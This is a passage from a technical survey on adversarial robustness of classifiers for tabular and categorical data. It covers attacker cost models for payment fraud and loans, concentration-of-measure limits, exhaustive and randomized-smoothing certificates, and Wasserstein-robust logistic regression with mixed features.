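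These errors undermine the argument about lower bounds. Even if each price is a cautious estimate on its own, the total may be higher than what the attacker pays. A model that is robust to every change priced within the attacker's budget could then still be vulnerable to other changes the attacker can afford.

Melo and colleagues avoid this by assigning a cost to each action instead of each column. Replacing a card and all its details costs 49 on their scale, however many features change as a result. They then update the features that depend on the card, such as the number of payments it made in the last 24 hours. Training with this method prevented performance losses of about 30% under moderate attacks, but reduced performance without attacks by 4% to 7%. The costs still came from judgement, and Melo and colleagues call them illustrative.

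Adding up a fixed price for each change can misstate the cost of an attack. A 1,000-dollar program for faking devices costs 10 cents per attack if the attacker uses it 10,000 times, but 100 dollars if they use it ten times. Changes can also cost more together than separately, for example if a new device, a new address and a new card in the same hour trigger an investigation.

### Where nobody is paying to fool the model

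Some tables have no plausible attacker whose costs could be measured. The work on robust embeddings criticizes earlier studies for testing robustness on breast-cancer data, because patients have no reason to want a wrong diagnosis and the features come from images taken by doctors. A hospital may still worry about errors in its records, but a clerk who picks the wrong category by mistake isn't looking for the most damaging change within a budget. The hospital would learn more by altering records at the rate at which such mistakes occur.

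Kireev and colleagues don't require the correct answer to stay the same after a change, because they consider any affordable record that achieves the attacker's goal a threat. This is reasonable for payment fraud, since a new email address doesn't turn a stolen card into an honest purchase. In loan applications, however, a change can also alter the correct answer. If applicant A repays 5,000 dollars of card debt to qualify for a loan, A has paid to change the model's decision, but the lender may be right to approve the application. A tester who assigns a price to changes in debt therefore has to separate false statements about debt from real repayments, and only the false statements should count as attacks.

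## What can be proved about robustness on categorical and mixed data

If an attack fails to change a model's answer, a longer or better search might still succeed, as in the botnet test described earlier. A proof of robustness must cover every allowed change, including those no attack has tried. Such proofs exist for categorical data, mostly under Hamming distance, but there is a limit on how robust any model can be under that distance.

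### A limit for independent features

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) derives the limit from concentration of measure, which is different from the distance concentration described earlier. Concentration of measure means that in some high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. If a table has n independent features, then for any model that misclassifies a non-negligible share of records, nearly every record is within a fixed multiple of √n changes of a misclassified one.

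We can calculate the number of changes from McDiarmid's inequality. Let f(x) be the smallest number of features that someone must change to turn record x into a misclassified record. Changing one feature of x can't raise or lower f by more than 1. For independent features, the inequality limits how often such a function strays far from its average a:

$$\Pr[f\le a-t]\le e^{-2t^2/n},\qquad \Pr[f\ge a+t]\le e^{-2t^2/n}$$

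Suppose the model misclassifies 1% of records. Those records have f = 0, so the first inequality with t = a gives 0.01 ≤ exp(−2a²/n), and a is therefore at most 1.52√n. The second inequality implies that f is 1.52√n or more above the average for at most 1% of records. So 99% of records lie within about 3.03√n changes of an error.

| Features | 99% of records are within | Share of the features |
|---|---|---|
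| 20 | 13 changes | 65% |
| 100 | 30 changes | 30% |
| 1,000 | 95 changes | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 303 changes | 3% |

This limit is weak for ordinary tables. With nine features or fewer it rules nothing out, because 3.03√n is then at least n. With 100 features, 3.03√n is about 30, and changing that many may describe a different customer. The limit is strong only for very wide tables, such as those that record thousands of properties of a software file, where an attacker might well be able to alter 3% of the features.

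Greater accuracy raises the limit only slightly. If the model misclassifies one record in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the limit rises from 30 changes to 36 for 100 features, and from 303 to 366 for 10,000 features.

The limit still leaves room for fairly robust models. For example, a model on 100 independent yes/no features with equal odds might err only on records with at least 62 yes answers, which are about 1% of the total. A typical record has 50 yes answers, so it is 12 changes away from an error. Reaching an error from 99% of records takes up to 24 changes, so the general figure of 30 cannot be lowered by much.

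Mahloujifar and colleagues count a changed record as an error only if the model's answer is wrong for the changed record itself. The change may also alter the right answer, so the theorem doesn't imply that trivial edits fool the model.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves that an algorithm can find these errors in time polynomial in the number of features, although trying random changes near the record would usually fail. The algorithm needs a way to check whether a record is an error, so an attacker using it must know the right answers.

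Their result also covers features that cost different amounts to change. The √n in the calculation above becomes the square root of the sum of the squared costs. If each of 100 features costs one dollar to change, 99% of records are within about 30 dollars of an error. If ten of those features cost 20 dollars each instead, that distance rises to 194 dollars, while changing every feature would cost 290 dollars.

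### Dependent features

The limit can fail completely when features depend on one another, as real features do. Suppose 100 columns all repeat the same yes/no answer, 1% of customers answered yes, and the model misclassifies exactly those customers. Every other customer is then 100 changes away from an error.

Most tables fall between this case and independence. If the 100 features form ten independent groups of ten, we can apply McDiarmid's inequality to the groups, however dependent the features within each group are. Changing a whole group can change f by up to 10, so the limit rises from 30 changes to 95.

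Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent features, but their attacker intervenes while a record is being generated instead of editing a finished one. The values are drawn at random one after another, each depending on those before it, and the attacker overrides a few draws. Later values then depend on the overrides. If the attacker changes employment type to "student", the age and income drawn afterwards are those of a student. The theorem limits the number of overrides, but the final record could differ from the original in almost every feature.

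Whether a real dataset is concentrated therefore has to be measured. Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question open for images, but in 2019 Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and two other researchers estimated concentration from samples of images and found that it could explain only part of image classifiers' vulnerability.

Such estimates have to restrict the error set to simple sets, such as all customers who match a short rule, because their share of the sample is close to their true probability. Suppose instead that the error set is any 100 records from a sample of 10,000, where each record has 100 independent four-category features. These 100 records make up 1% of the sample, and most of the others are more than 60 changes away from all of them. The limit of 30 doesn't apply here because the 100 records have almost no probability under the true distribution.

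### Checking every record

The most direct proof tries every allowed change. For n features with q categories each, the number of records within r changes of a given one, including the record itself, is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r}\binom{n}{j}(q-1)^j$$

With 20 features of 10 categories, and a millisecond per record, the check takes this long:

| Changes allowed | Records to check | Time for one starting record |
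|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 15,571 | 16 seconds |
| 3 | 846,631 | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 32.6 million | 9 hours |
| 5 | 948 million | 11 days |

If no record on the list changes the model's prediction, the proof is complete. It has no relaxation gap because it uses only whole categories. This check is practical for two or three changes to an important record, but not for a large table.

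An exhaustive check can still be possible with numerical features if the model consists of decision trees, because trees only compare each number with a fixed list of thresholds. If the lender's model uses 50 thresholds for age and 50 for income, each feature has 51 intervals within which the answer can't change. Together with the 100 combinations of employment type and email provider, this makes 260,100 cases, which cover every possible customer and take a little over four minutes to check.

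### Certificates from random votes

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer for a particular record. Randomized smoothing produces certificates without checking every possible change within that limit. It makes many random versions of a record, runs the model on each one, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original model.

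The best-known version of randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to numerical features and certifies robustness within an l2 ball. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) developed a version for categorical features. It keeps each feature's value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other categories, chosen uniformly at random.

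Suppose each feature has 10 categories, and each random version of a customer's record keeps a feature's value with probability 30% and changes it to each of the other nine with probability 7.8%. An attacker changes the customer's email provider from P to Q. Before the change, 30% of the random versions have P and 7.8% have Q. The change swaps these two shares and leaves the shares of the other eight providers the same. The share of versions the model rejects falls most if it rejects every version with P and none with Q, and even then it falls by only 30 − 7.8 = 22.2 percentage points. If the model rejects more than 72.2% of the versions before the change, it still rejects more than half afterwards, so no change to a single feature can reverse the decision.

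Lee and colleagues do this calculation for any number of changes. They sort the possible random versions by how much more likely each is from the original record than from the changed one, and assume that the votes come from the top of that list. The result is exact in the sense that, for a two-class decision, nobody can certify more changes from the vote share alone. For 10 categories per feature, their method gives these minimum vote shares:

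| Chance of keeping each value | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.6% | 99.96% | 99.999% |
| 50% | 94.4% | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 72.2% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 61.1% | 69.0% | 75.0% |

More noise makes certificates easier to obtain but the votes less accurate. If each value in a table with 20 features has a 30% chance of being kept, an average of six original values remain in each row. The model must then classify a customer from those six values mixed with 14 random ones, and many of the combinations could never occur in a real customer. Lee and colleagues tested their certificates on images and molecules, so their results provide little evidence about how well such a vote would work for loan applications.

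The tester also has to estimate the vote share from a sample. If 800 of 1,000 random versions produce a rejection, the true share is above about 76% with 99.9% confidence. With a 30% chance of keeping each value, that bound certifies one change but not two. With an 80% chance, even 1,000 unanimous votes certify only one change, and certifying two would take about 18,000 unanimous votes.

### Tables that are mostly zeros

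Many wide tables consist of yes/no flags that are nearly always "no", so random noise can add enough false "yes" flags to outnumber the few real ones. For example, in a network of 2,810 nodes with an average of six links each, flipping each possible link with a probability of only 1% adds about 28 false links per node (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020, *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*).

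Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use one probability for deleting a flag and another for adding one. Take the table from the section on high dimensions with 100 flags that each apply to 1% of customers. These are the vote shares needed to certify a change to one flag:

| Chance of deleting a flag | Chance of adding a flag | To certify one deletion | To certify one addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
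| 60% | 1% | 69.7% | 82.5% |

The settings in both rows add about one false flag per customer. Those in the second row make certificates much easier to obtain but hide 60% of the real flags in each random version.

The certificate also has separate limits for additions and deletions, which suits features that an attacker can change in only one direction. It works less well on one-hot columns, because every change of category deletes one entry and adds another, so the tester has to certify both together. The noise also produces records with no provider or with two.

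The method is also fast. For n changes, the calculation has to consider n + 1 groups of random versions, however many features the table has. In earlier exact methods, the number of groups grew with the square of the number of features.

### What one certified change is worth

A certificate for two changes covers any two features. Kireev and colleagues priced the changes an attacker could make to a card payment at 10 cents for a device, 20 cents for an email address and 20 dollars for a card. At these prices, an attacker needs at least 30 cents to make two changes and 20.30 dollars to make three. So a certificate for one change protects only against budgets below 30 cents, while a certificate for two protects against any budget below 20.30 dollars. In general, a certificate for r changes protects against any budget below the total price of the r + 1 cheapest changes, provided that no single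 purchase pays for several of them.

A certificate can also prove that a model does not respond to a change that should affect its decision. If the lender's model is certified to keep approving an applicant after any one change, it would still approve that applicant after a job loss. A model that approves everyone is certified for any number of changes. A high certified number of changes is therefore desirable only if the right answer stays the same throughout the certified region.

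One way to deal with this is to randomize only the features that an attacker could falsify. The certificate then covers changes to email provider and device, and the prediction can still depend on employment. But the lender has to decide which features to randomize, and employment is hard to classify because it can change genuinely or be falsified with a fake payslip.

### Training for a table that might shift

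The lender may worry more about next year's customers differing from this year's than about a single altered record. The Wasserstein distance measures such differences as the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one table into another. In *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022) train a logistic regression to perform as well as possible on the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the training data.

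This requires a distance between individual records. For numerical features x, nominal features z and label y, Selvi and colleagues use

$$d=\|x-x'\|+\left(\text{number of nominal features that differ}\right)^{1/p}+\kappa\,[\,y\ne y'\,]$$

where the last term is κ if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. With p = 1, the middle term is Hamming distance.

The budget ε limits the average change, so the worst distribution may change every record slightly or a single record by a large amount. Suppose the lender has 1,000 customers, scales income to run from 0 to 1, and sets p = 1 and ε = 0.05. The budget is then enough to change one category for 50 customers, everyone's income by 10,000 dollars, or one customer's income by 10 million dollars.

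If the labels can't change, the training problem becomes

$$\min_{\beta,\lambda,s}\ \lambda\varepsilon+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_\beta(x_i,z,y_i)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)\le s_i$$

with a further condition that λ limits the size of the coefficients on numerical features. Here ℓ is the model's loss, β its coefficients, and λ the price of moving a record by one unit. The constraint must hold for every customer i and every combination of categories z. With 1,000 customers and 20 features of 10 categories, that makes 10²³ constraints.

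Selvi and colleagues solve the problem without listing every constraint. They start with a few, find the one that the solution violates most for each customer, add it and solve again. Finding that constraint is easy because logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Suppose the worst available switch of email provider raises the score against a customer by 0.9, the worst switch of employment type by 0.4 and the worst switch of device by 0.1. The worst single change is then to the provider, and the worst pair of changes is to the provider and employment type. With 20 features, the search compares only 21 candidates per customer, one for each number of changes from 0 to 20.

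They also prove that an algorithm can solve the whole problem to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time, although the problem is NP-hard for loss functions in general. This algorithm is slow in practice. They use a faster one, but nobody has shown that it always needs only a polynomial number of rounds. Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, extend the results to other linear classifiers and to linear regression. Extending them to decision trees and neural networks is left for future research.

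If all features are numerical and the labels can't change, this kind of training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on large coefficients. Belbasi and colleagues prove that once some features are categorical and the radius is large enough, no penalty on the coefficients can reproduce it. A likely reason is that a customer already in the worst category can't move to a worse one, so the possible damage depends on the customers' categories as well as the coefficients.

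### When categories become numbers

Treating the one-hot columns as ordinary numbers would make the training problem much smaller, but the model could then be trained to withstand records that cannot exist. Selvi and colleagues tried this with a single feature that can only be −1 or 1 and whose true coefficient is 1. The worst-case distribution included a record in which the feature was 15,312. Guarding against such records shrank the coefficient estimates so much that the true value was consistently outside the middle 70% of them, however much data was used.

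Belbasi and colleagues show that keeping the values inside the simplex solves the problem, but only with a suitable distance. For p = 1, their distance is half the l1 distance on a full set of one-hot columns, so moving halfway to another category covers half the distance of a complete switch. The loss is a convex function of the model's score, so the worst point is always a corner and there is no relaxation gap.

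The result fails for another distance, which drops one of the one-hot columns and takes the largest difference across the rest. If the dropped column is "salaried", a salaried customer is (0, 0), a retired one (1, 0) and a student (0, 1). The point (0.5, 0.5) is half retired, half student and not at all salaried, but it is only half as far from salaried as a real switch is. The worst distribution could therefore use these mixtures to move customers entirely out of "salaried" over half the distance.

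Even with the right distance, solving the relaxed problem is slower than adding constraints one by one. For one classifier, with 2,500 records and 30 features, about three quarters of them categorical, the relaxed problem took 147 seconds and adding constraints took 1.2 seconds.

### Benchmark gains

Selvi and colleagues compared four variants of their method with ordinary logistic regression and four penalized versions on 14 datasets with only categorical features. At least one of their variants had the lowest error, sometimes in a tie, on 12 datasets. If all nine methods were equally good, this would have happened on about six datasets by chance.

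A comparison between two fixed methods is more informative. With the same type of penalty added to both, and the larger of the two label weights, the robust version had a lower error than ordinary logistic regression on 10 datasets, a higher error on three and the same error on one. The average reduction was only 0.2 percentage points, and the largest was from 17.8% to 15.8%, on a dataset of heart scans.

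Belbasi and colleagues compared a model that handles mixed features with a version that treats categories as unbounded numbers. For logistic regression on eight full datasets, the mixed-feature model had a lower error on five, tied on two and had a higher error on one. Its largest gain was on lymphography records, where its error was 14.7%, compared with 17.4% for the other version. Treating categories correctly therefore seems to help a little on most tables and quite a lot on a few.

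These experiments chose the radius ε by trying several values on held-out data, which is a sensible way to improve accuracy but gives up most of the guarantee. The training objective is an upper limit on next year's average loss only if next year's customers are within ε of this year's, and held-out records from this year can't establish that. Even if they are, the limit applies only to the average, so the model can still fail badly for a particular customer.

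### Weights for likely shifts

Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, give each feature its own weight, so that features that are likely to shift cost less to move. If a nominal feature has q categories and keeps its value with probability ρ, its weight is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{\rho\,(q-1)}{1-\rho}$$

This weight is the logarithm of how much more likely the feature is to keep its value than to switch to one particular other category. Suppose 90% of the lender's customers will keep their employment type and 60% will keep their email provider. The weights are ln 36 = 3.58 for employment and ln 28.5 = 3.35 for the provider. They are almost equal, even though customers change providers four times as often, because those changes are spread over 19 alternatives. If the lender merged the 20 providers into four groups and 60% of customers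 still stayed in the same group, the provider weight would fall to ln 4.5 = 1.50.

The weight of a numeric feature depends on how far most of its values will move. If 90% of incomes change by at most 10,000 dollars, a change of that size counts as 2.30. A change of employment type then counts as much as a change of about 15,600 dollars in income. This exchange rate comes from stated beliefs about the future, which the lender can later check, rather than from ranges or standard deviations.

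The shortcut that Selvi and colleagues used doesn't work when the weights differ, because the distance is no longer a simple count. Sun and colleagues instead represent the possible changes as paths through a graph. Their method was up to 408 times faster on average when all the weights were 1. It slows down when there are many distinct distances, so they round the weights. On a dataset of hearing disorders, solving took 142 seconds with whole-number weights and an hour and a half with weights rounded to one decimal place.

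Sun and colleagues tested the model on 13 datasets, each with thousands of randomly shifted test sets. The largest gains over equal weights were 18% in average AUC and 48% in worst AUC. The comparison favours the new method, because they gave it the probabilities that generated the shifts but tuned the competing methods on unshifted data. They also repeated the test with probabilities that were off by up to 0.2, and report that the model stayed robust.

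### The distance inside the guarantee

Every guarantee in this section depends on the distance used to state it. For example, the customer from the section on scaling who earns 10 million dollars would stretch the min-max scale for income. The proof would remain correct, but a Wasserstein radius of 0.05 would let every income move by 500,000 dollars instead of 10,000.

Certificates depend in the same way on how the lender divides information into columns. Suppose it stores an address as street, city and postcode. Moving to another city changes all three features, so a certificate for two changes doesn't cover the move. That certificate does cover impossible addresses that combine the old street with a new city. If the lender stored the whole address as one feature, a certificate for a single change would cover the move.
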